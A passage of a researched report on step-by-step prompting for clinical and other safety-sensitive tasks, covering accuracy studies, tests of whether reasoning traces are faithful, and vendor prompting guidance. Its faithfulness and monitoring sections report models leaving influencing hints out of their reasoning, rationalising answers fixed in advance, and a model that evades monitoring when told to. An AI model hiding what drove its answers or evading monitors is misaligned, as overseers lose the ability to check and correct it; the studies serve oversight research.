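The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points, and ten of them gained less than 1. None of the 19 models in the top fifth improved. Wu and colleagues found that stronger models lost less on average, but strength only weakly predicts an individual model's result, since losses in the top fifth ranged from 0.4 to 6.6 points. The direct prompt didn't stop DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models from using their built-in thinking, so their losses come from the additional request for written steps.

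The wording of the prompts probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers wrote four versions of each prompt for every task and reran four models, and asking for steps lowered the scores each time. However, they didn't test worked examples or voting.

### Long traces and poor grounding

Wu and colleagues propose that errors accumulate in long traces. They sorted four models' responses into ten groups by trace length and compared each group with direct answers to the same cases. The relative loss in score grew with trace length, from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o. Comparing the same cases removes much of the effect of difficulty, but not all of it, because scores were lower on the cases with long traces, and losing the same number of points is a larger relative loss when the score is lower. For example, a loss of 3 points is 5% of a score of 60 but 10% of a score of 30.

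They also suggest that the reasoning drifts away from the record. To measure this, they used software to list the medical concepts in the record, $C_x$, and those in the trace, $C_r$, and calculated

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_r \cup C_x|} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_x|}$$

If a record mentions asthma, a rash and ibuprofen, and the trace mentions asthma, a rash and penicillin, they share two of four distinct concepts, so the overlap is 0.5. The trace includes two of the record's three concepts, so the coverage is 0.67. Reasoning steps did less harm when overlap and coverage were high. Direct answers were also better in those cases, so the cases may have been easier. Still, the result gives some support to prompts that make a model copy out the relevant words before it reasons.

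OpenAI's o3 judged the traces of four models on three tasks, one predicting patient deaths and two involving diagnosis. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and 25.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. Me-LLaMA 70B, a medical model, left out important facts in 87.8% of its traces. A clinician who reviewed a sample of 200 agreed with nearly every error o3 had flagged, but this doesn't show how many errors o3 missed. One mistake the review highlighted was treating a condition from the patient's past as current. A dosing model could make the same mistake by using a patient's weight from last year.

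In some models, part of the harm may come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read rather than from reasoning. For the analysis of medical concepts, the researchers used only models that gave a valid answer more than 90% of the time when reasoning in steps, which implies that others didn't.

### Narrow questions about a record

Step-by-step prompts did better when researchers broke the work into specific questions. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026) had 22 open-weight models read 2,416 reports on operations to remove blood clots from stroke patients' arteries. The models answered eight questions about each report, such as whether the doctors had placed a stent in the carotid artery, and chose each answer from a fixed set that included "unknown". One prompt asked for a "quick, instinctual response". The other told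 the model to identify the relevant information, apply clinical logic and explain its decision before answering.

Chain-of-thought prompting gave equal or better results in every size group. It helped most with questions that required some inference. Qwen3-8B improved from 83.7% to 85.3% on identifying the site of the blockage, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, improved from 61.6% to 74.7% on judging the severity of the stroke. Chain-of-thought prompting made little difference on facts that the reports state outright, such as the use of a stent.

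Llama 3.3 70B lost 3 points with step-by-step prompting in Wu and colleagues' tests, but did as well or better with it in Zhong and colleagues' tests. The prompts probably explain part of the difference. Zhong and colleagues asked one question at a time and told the model to find the relevant passage first, which is much more specific than "step by step". Their direct prompt may also have been unusually weak, because it told the model to answer on instinct.

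The choice of cases may also have favoured step-by-step reasoning. Hospital staff had taken some of the reference answers from separate tables, so the reports didn't always contain them. To exclude such cases, the researchers tested the other models only on cases where Llama 3.3 70B had given a valid answer using step-by-step reasoning. They acknowledge that this could bias the results.

They also had two senior stroke physicians and four medical students review 160 cases in which Llama and the staff disagreed, 20 for each question. The reviewers sided with the model in all 20 cases about whether the patient had received a clot-dissolving drug, but in only one of the 20 about whether doctors had widened an artery inside the skull with a balloon. Doctors describe that procedure in many ways, such as "balloon remodeling", and the model apparently didn't recognize them as the same thing. The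 average accuracy of 94.8% doesn't show this weakness. Listing synonyms in the prompt might correct it, but voting probably would not, because the error is systematic.

Other extraction studies also support asking for specific steps rather than making a general request. In *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (2026), which tested English and Turkish, reasoning tied to the output format did best, while a fixed reasoning template barely improved on the ordinary prompt. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* found that models scored a neuropsychological test more accurately when the step-by-step prompt included worked examples. Averaging three runs was no better than a single run with examples.

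*Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models* tested how well Llama 3.3 70B could classify patients' tumour responses to treatment from 142 reports. The model was right 81% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and voting, and 72% with a direct prompt. Voting may have mattered more, but the study combined the two techniques, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

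### Doses and risk scores

Written steps usually help most with calculation, which *MedCalc-Bench* (2024) tests in medicine. It gives a model a patient's notes and asks for a result that doctors normally get from a formula or scoring rule. A model can fail by recalling the wrong formula, extracting the wrong facts from the notes, or making an arithmetic mistake. When models reasoned step by step without an example, more than half of their errors came from using the wrong formula. With one worked example, which in effect supplied the formula, that share fell below half in every model, and extraction and arithmetic errors made up a larger share.

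The benchmark itself proved unreliable. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) documents more than 20 errors in the official calculators, including wrong coefficients in a standard formula for kidney function. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) removed 108 of 1,048 cases as faulty or out of date. A hospital that tests a dosing prompt should therefore have a pharmacist check the answer key as well as the model's answers.

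The audit of the calculators proposes putting the formula in the prompt, which helps only with errors that come from the model misremembering it. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports that models in the original tests often failed even when they had the right calculator, so a person or a second system should also check the values the model extracts.

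The leading models of 2024 could already calculate simple paediatric doses. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered every question correctly, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B got about a third wrong.

Doses for patients with failing kidneys are harder to work out because there is often no agreed formula. In mid-2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (*User Beware*, 2026) asked six free chatbots about antibiotic doses for three such patients. Six researchers each put every case to every chatbot and then asked it to explain its answer. Agreement with the researchers' reading of the medical literature ranged from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a service built for clinicians.

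About 39% of the chatbots' responses included equations for how the body processes a drug, and 95% of those responses used suitable equations, but the doses could still be wrong. For a 10 kg child, Claude correctly calculated how fast the dialysis machine would clear the drug, then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, when the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg. It also converted its own dose incorrectly, giving 13 to 17 mg per kg per hour instead of 1.3 to 1.7. A doctor who saw the sound equations might well have trusted the dose. The study didn't compare prompts, so we don't know from it whether a better prompt would have prevented such errors.

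### Repeating the same case

Hambrick and colleagues also had each researcher enter the same cases into one chatbot three times. In the worst case, the recommended daily doses differed by 1,000%, so the highest was eleven times the lowest. The average difference was 50% for OpenEvidence and 469% for ChatGPT.

AI reviews of real patients' medication can also vary between runs. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), researchers ran an AI system ten times on each patient's unchanged record. Only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) got highly consistent results. The language model that scored the reviews was about five times as consistent as the system, so it caused little of the variation.

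### Triage and predicting deaths

In triage, staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. The task depends largely on judgement, and models do much worse at it than on exams. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with doctors' decisions on 39,375 real cases at a Greek hospital. The two best, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same urgency level as the doctors 61.7% of the time. Doctors make mistakes too, so agreeing with them isn't quite the same as being right. The study also didn't compare prompts.

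Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared prompts on a related task in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5.3 Instant 18 facts about each of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain and asked for each patient's probability of dying in hospital. The table counts a patient as flagged if the model put that probability at 50% or higher. The survivor counts are approximate, worked out from the published rates.

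| | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the 86 patients who died | 83 | 77 |
| Flagged, of the 349 who survived | 154 | 122 |
| Chance that a patient who died gets a higher probability than one who survived | 87.4% | 86.8% |

With the step-by-step prompt, the model missed six more deaths and raised about 32 fewer false alarms, but it was no better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived. When the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each prompt to balance the two kinds of error, the prompts gave almost the same results. The step-by-step prompt had mainly changed how the model used the probability scale. A hospital that sends an alert at 50% could therefore miss more patients after changing the prompt, even if overall performance stayed the same. A conventional statistical model trained on 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals scored 91.3% on the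 measure in the last row, higher than either prompt.

Worked examples caused a larger shift. Kuo and colleagues used only patients who had died as examples. When the prompt included these examples but no steps, the model flagged 62% of the survivors. This resembles Liu's finding that examples that all have the same answer push a model towards that answer.

In this comparison, however, the researchers submitted all 435 patients in a single batch and asked for a table with one added column of probabilities, so the model may have done little reasoning about any individual patient, even when told to reason step by step. They also ran each prompt only once, and repeated runs of the same prompt might have differed as much as the results from different prompts did.

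### Law, engineering and driving

Outside medicine, Nori and colleagues tried Medprompt on eight more sets of exam questions, covering nursing (two sets), law, accounting, electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy and psychology. GPT-4 scored 7.3 points higher on average than with a plain prompt, close to the 7.1-point gain on the medical sets. But the researchers tested the whole method at once, so the gain from written steps alone is unknown. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from advising on a contract or finding the hazards in a design.

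The medical results suggest what to test in legal work and hazard analysis. Lawyers often analyse a case in a fixed order: the issue, the rule, how the rule applies, and the conclusion. A prompt can tell a model to follow that order, much as Zhong and colleagues told models to find the relevant information first. Software can check whether a quoted clause appears in the contract, but a lawyer has to judge whether it applies. In hazard analysis, an engineer can recalculate a load or simulate a failure the model listed, but neither check will reveal a hazard the model left out.

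Driving also requires fast decisions. In the stroke study, the most accurate models took up to about 190 seconds per case when they reasoned in steps, which is acceptable for reviewing old records but too slow for deciding whether to brake.

Professional standards for testing prompts are still incomplete, even in medicine. The Greek triage study followed TRIPOD-AI, a guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. Kuo and colleagues concluded that no single reporting guideline fully covered their comparison of prompts with a trained model.

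*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) uses a test design that a deployer can borrow. It asks models 230 questions about over-the-counter medicines, each in four ways: alone, with a checklist of things to verify, with the facts from the drug's label, and with both. This separates the effect of telling a model how to reason from the effect of giving it the information it needs. Each model answers every prompt five times, and the study reports consistency separately from accuracy.

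## Can the written reasoning be used to check the answer?

If a model gives only a dose, such as "11.25 ml", a reviewer can't see how it reached that number. If it also shows its working, a pharmacist can see that it divided by 24 mg per ml, check that concentration against the bottle, and find any wrong step. An auditor can see which rule the model cited when it withheld a dose. Many researchers value written reasoning for similar reasons. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that 16 of the 42 on medical AI and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems treated it as a way to make a model interpretable.

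A reviewer who uses a trace to check an answer can run into two problems. The steps may be invalid, or they may be valid but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A trace with the second problem is called unfaithful.

Suppose a nurse adds "I make it 11.25 ml" to the chart of the 18 kg child, and the model writes out a correct calculation ending in 11.25. The dose is right even if the model took the number from the nurse. But a model that does this may also write a calculation ending in 2.25 if the nurse mistakenly writes that instead. The trace doesn't need to be faithful for a pharmacist who can check every step of one calculation, but it does for an auditor who wants to know which rule governed a decision, or for anyone who uses past traces to predict how the model will behave.

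*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares the problem to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well on exams but will fail when the answer depends on a subtle finding on a heart recording.

### Early tests of faithfulness

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added a bias to the prompt and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two such biases: worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, and answers attributed to an authority. The biases systematically changed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

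In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the trace instead. They had a 175-billion-parameter model reason about multiple-choice questions from eight test sets, then cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer however early they cut the trace, the later steps probably didn't contribute to it.

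The results depended heavily on the task. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning steps, the model answered 82% to 96% of the science questions correctly, but only 28% of the algebra problems. A test that inserted a mistake into the written reasoning and let the model continue from there ranked the tasks in nearly the same order.

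The accuracy gain from reasoning was a poor guide to whether the model's answers depended on its written steps. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on the steps more than they did in any other question set except algebra. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the steps, which is consistent with larger models needing them less.

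Under these tests, a model counts as less faithful if it detects a planted mistake and still gives the right answer, although a hospital would want that behaviour.

Breaking up a question can make a model rely more on its written reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested models that answered a series of smaller questions before the main one. Corrupting those intermediate answers changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did.

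### Do models admit to using a hint?

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic adapted the planted-bias test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as an answer in the question's hidden data, and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the model's answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

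Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The developer and training method predicted the acknowledgment rate better than the model's size did. When the hint was someone's opinion of the right answer, like the nurse's note, the average acknowledgment rate was 53.9%.

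The exact figures depend on who or what is judging. When Young applied three automated methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and two of the methods barely agreed on hints that gave an opinion.

In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission, though an answer may also omit the hint because it is short. Either way, a reviewer who reads only the final answer's explanation will miss most of these influences.

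*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influenced their answers significantly more often than non-reasoning models do, even after allowing for false positives.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint can make a trace incomplete without making it unfaithful. A short text can't list all of the many parallel influences in a model's computation. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair defence of the traces as partial accounts, but it is less reassuring to an auditor, because the omitted influence may be the one that decided the answer.

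### Contradictions without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Each model answered each question ten times.

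Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere, and answered no. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might find it reasonable.

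The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on similar questions.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, small thinking budget | 0.04% |

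Claude 3.7 Sonnet did extremely well here, although it mentioned only a quarter of the hints in the earlier test. The two results are compatible because a model can be consistent when nothing in the prompt steers it towards an answer, but still fail to mention a hint that does.

The strict criteria will have missed milder cases, but some flagged pairs may not involve rationalisation, because swapping the names can change which facts a model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt that this explains most cases, partly because models often kept the same facts for one wording and altered them for the other.

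### Answers readable before the first step

If a model's answer is set before it starts writing, its internal activations should contain some sign of that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the activations just before the first word of reasoning and trained a simple probe to predict the final yes-or-no answer from them. The table averages the results over the five models. A probe score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

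| Task | Accuracy gain from steps, in points | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.996 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | −0.2 | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 9.4 | 0.910 |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows from premises | 9.7 | 0.748 |

On the first two tasks, the steps added almost nothing and the answer was almost perfectly predictable. Prediction was hardest for logical deduction, where models have more to work out. However, how much the steps help is only loosely related to how hard the answer is to predict. Of all the models, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from the steps on logical deduction, but its answers on that task were the easiest to predict.

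Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, much more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In others, it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A pharmacist could catch either error by checking the facts and the logic, but not by judging how fluent the reasoning sounds.

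These results don't prove that the answer was fixed before the first step. The push continued through the whole trace, so it shows only that this direction in the activations influences the answer. The steps could also still change an answer the model initially favored. On the anachronism task, replacing the trace with a misleading one reversed more than half of the answers in every model. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns against treating a decodable answer as a decision, and the same caution applies to the refusals that Ri and colleagues predicted.

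Final answers are harder to decode from larger reasoning models. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) decoded them from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS only with a probe that combined information from many tokens. Simple probes like those of Cox and colleagues did little better than chance.

### When a model needs its written steps

Most of these tests used questions or hints that a model can handle without writing anything down. For example, a model can use the hint "a professor thinks the answer is A" without mentioning it. When a model can't solve a problem without written steps, the trace has to contain some of the information that leads to the answer, because the model has nowhere else to keep it.

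METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It gave three models mathematical problems that they couldn't solve, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others had to be worked out, such as a note that the answer was 4,002 plus the number of characters in a certain phrase. METR counted a clue as needing written steps if a model, answering without any reasoning, gave the clue's correct solution a probability of 1% or less.

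METR examined 21,272 runs with clues of that kind and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its reasoning steps nor mentioned the clue. Even those three may have been labelling errors. This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests, because a model could pass by showing its main steps without acknowledging that they came from a clue. When METR required that acknowledgement, the models often failed, even on complex clues.

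Traces were also useful for detecting clues that the models used but didn't mention. A second model that read only the problem, the trace and the answer caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. These false alarms would be a burden if hidden influences were rare. If one trace in 1,000 had one, a hospital would investigate about 38 false alarms for every real case.

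The test also made concealment less likely, because METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably. The results still held up under modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning.

The argument implies that a trace is better evidence of how a model reached its answer in a long calculation than in a quick judgement. A model reconciling 30 entries in a medication record probably has to use the totals it writes down, whereas a model judging that a patient's complaint isn't urgent may decide immediately and then write reasons for the decision.

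As models improve, they can complete more tasks without a written trace. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that the set of tasks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete this way is "greatly expanded", and that OpenAI found its traces substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Google DeepMind also described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging, although its traces remain legible and informative. Press reports attribute Astra's ability to a design that passes text through the model's layers repeatedly, which would allow more work per token, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. A simple dose calculation is probably already among the tasks that models can complete without a trace.

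OpenAI adds that Astra's ability to evade monitoring, which testers saw mostly when they told it to do so, may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The argument from necessity predicts this limit. Outsiders have little information for checking such statements. Davies and Bearman propose five measures for developers to publish, including scores on a range of faithfulness tests, and found that none of the three leading developers reports all five.

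### Do traces help people catch mistakes?

Even a perfectly faithful trace is useful to a reviewer only if it helps them tell good answers from bad. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions in six formats and asked them to find errors planted in some of the solutions. The table gives four of the formats.

| Format | Found the wrong step | Saw an error in a correct trace | Preferred overall |
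|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Answer first, no reasoning requested | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |

Participants liked the plan-first format best but were poor at finding errors in it. A hospital should therefore test formats on planted errors instead of asking staff which they prefer. Each percentage comes from at most 50 judgements, so small differences mean little. The planted errors were also easy to define, such as a wrong sum or a statement that contradicted the problem, and may have been easier to find than a model's natural mistakes.

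People do less well when they can't check the steps themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people with a high-school education to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

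| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they told the two apart as well as people who saw arguments for and against the answer. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against improve people's judgement. But the trace didn't help people reject wrong answers, and rejecting them is the main reason to have a reviewer in safety-sensitive work.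 Arguments for and against may help more with this, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point difference could be chance.

People were also poor judges of how well the explanations helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They rated the raw trace least helpful and the one-sided argument most helpful, although a different model had written that argument afterwards.

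Radiologists showed a similar pattern in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which had 101 of them diagnose 20 cases. Those who received GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

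Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with the step-by-step prompt and 75% with the standard one. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the explanations had no significant effect. They point out that this also removed the cases where AI support made the most difference.

When the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the standard advice 30.6% of the time. The reasoning didn't make them any better at rejecting bad advice. When the AI gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and its first choice and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed that first choice 80% of the time.

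Other studies have found more direct harm. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given links to sources or noticed inconsistencies in the explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people who received an AI-written explanation were worse at detecting the AI's errors than people who received other supporting information. The paper suggests that automating the search for evidence is safer than automating the judgement about it.

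### Errors that become harder to detect

Software can also flag likely errors, for example by checking how much probability the model gave to its answer. A low probability is a warning sign, but step-by-step prompting can make it less reliable. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, measured how well this probability separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions, where a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation.

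| Question set | Accuracy, direct → with steps | Separation, direct → with steps |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.5% → 97.7% | 86.0 → 77.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 79.8 → 74.7 |
| MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 80.0 → 76.1 |

The model made fewer errors after reasoning, but the remaining errors were harder to distinguish from correct answers. Like the reasoning judges of Bai and colleagues, the model usually gave its answer a high probability after writing out steps, whether or not the answer was correct. In one example, a model answered both with and without steps that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer (it is closest in early January). The detection software gave the answer without steps a high risk score, but the answer with steps only an average score.

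Some of the drop may come from which errors remained. If reasoning corrected the mistakes the model was least sure of, the rest would be harder to detect even if reasoning had no effect on confidence. The models were also small. Still, as with Kuo and colleagues' predictions of deaths, the cut-off needs to be set again when the prompt changes.

Checks that compare several responses to the same question worked better than those based on internal signals or on asking the model how sure it was. However, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* found that clinical models could give consistent answers even when their reasoning differed between runs or was made up afterwards.

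### What a reviewer can verify without trusting the trace

A reviewer can check the parts of a trace that refer to things outside it, even if the trace is not faithful. The table lists what each check leaves unresolved.

| Item in the trace | Check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Find the exact words in the chart, with their date | Another entry may contradict it |
| Arithmetic | Recalculate it in code from the original values | The formula may not suit the patient |
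| Citation | Open the source and read the passage | The source may be out of date, or the model may have ignored better ones |
| Rule number | Look up the current rule and compare its conditions with the case | A different rule may also apply |

The reviewer should see the original text next to the model's claim. For simple facts, the relevant passage may be enough. *To Believe or Not To Believe* found that, for answers that combined several pieces of information, people were somewhat more accurate with the whole document than with selected passages or an explanation. This matters for a medication review, where the decisive entry may be one the model left out.

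Testing whether a cited rule influenced the answer requires a different check, in which an auditor changes the input and runs the case again. Suppose a trace states that the model may propose a dose because the chart records no known allergies, as the hospital's rule requires. The auditor can delete the allergy entry and rerun the case several times. If the model still proposes a dose, the rule was not controlling its behaviour, even if the trace cited it accurately. The auditor can also add a wrong suggestion from a nurse and see whether the dose changes.

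The same approach can measure whether traces are worth an auditor's time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has one model predict another's answers to altered versions of a question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The value of the explanation is

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}$$

The paper reports that models' explanations help predict their behaviour. A hospital could run a version of this test with its own staff. If pharmacists correctly predict the model's response to 70 of 100 altered charts without the traces and 85 with them, the traces help predict how it will act. If they get 70 both times, the traces may still help them check individual doses, but help little in predicting the model's response to the next chart.

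## What can a prompt still control when the model reasons by default?

Deployers often cannot see the reasoning traces of the leading commercial models of 2026, so they cannot review them. The developer decides whether the model reasons and how much of that reasoning others can read. The deployer's prompt still sets the task, the limits and the evidence an answer must include, and a separate setting controls how much work the model does.

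### From "think step by step" to outcomes and limits

When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, it began advising developers to avoid chain-of-thought prompts. *Reasoning best practices*, its guide to models such as o1 and o3, explains that these models already reason internally and that telling them to "think step by step" can sometimes make them do worse. OpenAI gives no figures, but the advice fits the Wharton tests, in which the instruction did little for reasoning models.

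With GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the advice from one phrase to the whole prompt. Its *Model guidance* recommends describing the desired outcome, the criteria for success, the available evidence and the side effects the model may cause, and prescribing steps only where the exact path matters. Older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed help to stay on track, but the same instructions can make a newer model's answers mechanical. The guidance also suggests keeping words like ALWAYS and NEVER for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and required fields.

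Rewritten along these lines, the paracetamol prompt might read:

> Work out the volume of one dose from the chart below. Use the dose calculator for the arithmetic.
> A good answer gives the volume in ml and quotes the chart entries for weight, allergy status, dose per kilogram and strength.
> If an entry is missing, has no unit or conflicts with another, give no volume. Name the smallest piece of information that would resolve the problem.
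> A blank allergy field does not mean the child has no allergies.
> NEVER propose a dose before the allergy status is on the chart.
> Prepare the order for a pharmacist to approve. Do not release it.

The prompt no longer has numbered steps, and the only sequence it still requires is itself a safety rule. The line about the smallest piece of information adapts one of OpenAI's examples, and the line about the blank field applies OpenAI's warning that missing evidence shouldn't automatically become a "no". The prompt leaves out the output format because OpenAI recommends handling that with structured output.

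According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal tests of coding agents. They also cut total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. The company calls these ranges "directional" and tells developers to check any change on their own tasks.

The caveat is needed because OpenAI doesn't specify whether the gain is relative or in percentage points, so a score of 60% might have risen to 66–69% or to 70–75%. Making a prompt leaner can also mean cutting repeated instructions, examples and long tool descriptions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of removing prescribed steps. And a model could break a safety rule once in a thousand cases without noticeably changing its average score on coding tasks.

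The procedure OpenAI describes is more useful to a hospital than OpenAI's figures. A developer starts with a prompt that works, removes one group of instructions, examples or tools, and reruns the same tests. The tests have to include cases where each safety rule makes a difference. If every test chart lists the patient's allergies, deleting the allergy rule will appear to do no harm.

OpenAI also advises stating each instruction only once, because repeating "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 ask permission for harmless actions. Fu and colleagues improved compliance by repeating a constraint, but they repeated it inside the reasoning traces of open-weight models. Stating a rule once is a reasonable starting point for a current model, but the deployer should test it.

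### Approval limits and stray instructions

Newer agents can take many actions before anyone reviews them, so OpenAI's recent guides include sample text on what a model may do without asking first. For GPT-5.6, the sample lets the model make local changes the user has requested and run harmless checks on them. The model must ask before it makes a purchase, destroys anything, writes to an outside system or significantly expands the task.

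OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* adds that the model should ask for approval only after it has prepared something a person can review. A pharmacist would then see a finished order with its supporting quotations, instead of a question about whether to start the calculation.

The same sample prompt also suits a hospital poorly in other ways. It tells the model not to add "safety/compliance checklists due to hypothetical risk", and it treats anything the task strongly implies as already authorised. OpenAI wrote it for users who find that GPT-6 Astra stops too often. A hospital that copied the prompt unchanged could lose pauses it needs.

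GPT-6 Astra is also more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in other files it reads. Many agents load skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task. An old skill file with last year's dosing limits could influence the model even if the main prompt is correct. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing skill files. For cases where a skill makes the model pause or leave work unfinished, it also suggests instructing the model to name the file, quote the relevant sentence, and distinguish what the file requires from the model's own interpretation. The quote lets a reviewer at least check that the sentence exists in the file.

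### Anthropic's advice, and step-by-step prompting as a fallback

Anthropic also prefers general instructions to a hand-written plan. Its *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for this one and can lower the quality of its output. A brief instruction now works about as well as a list of every unwanted behaviour.

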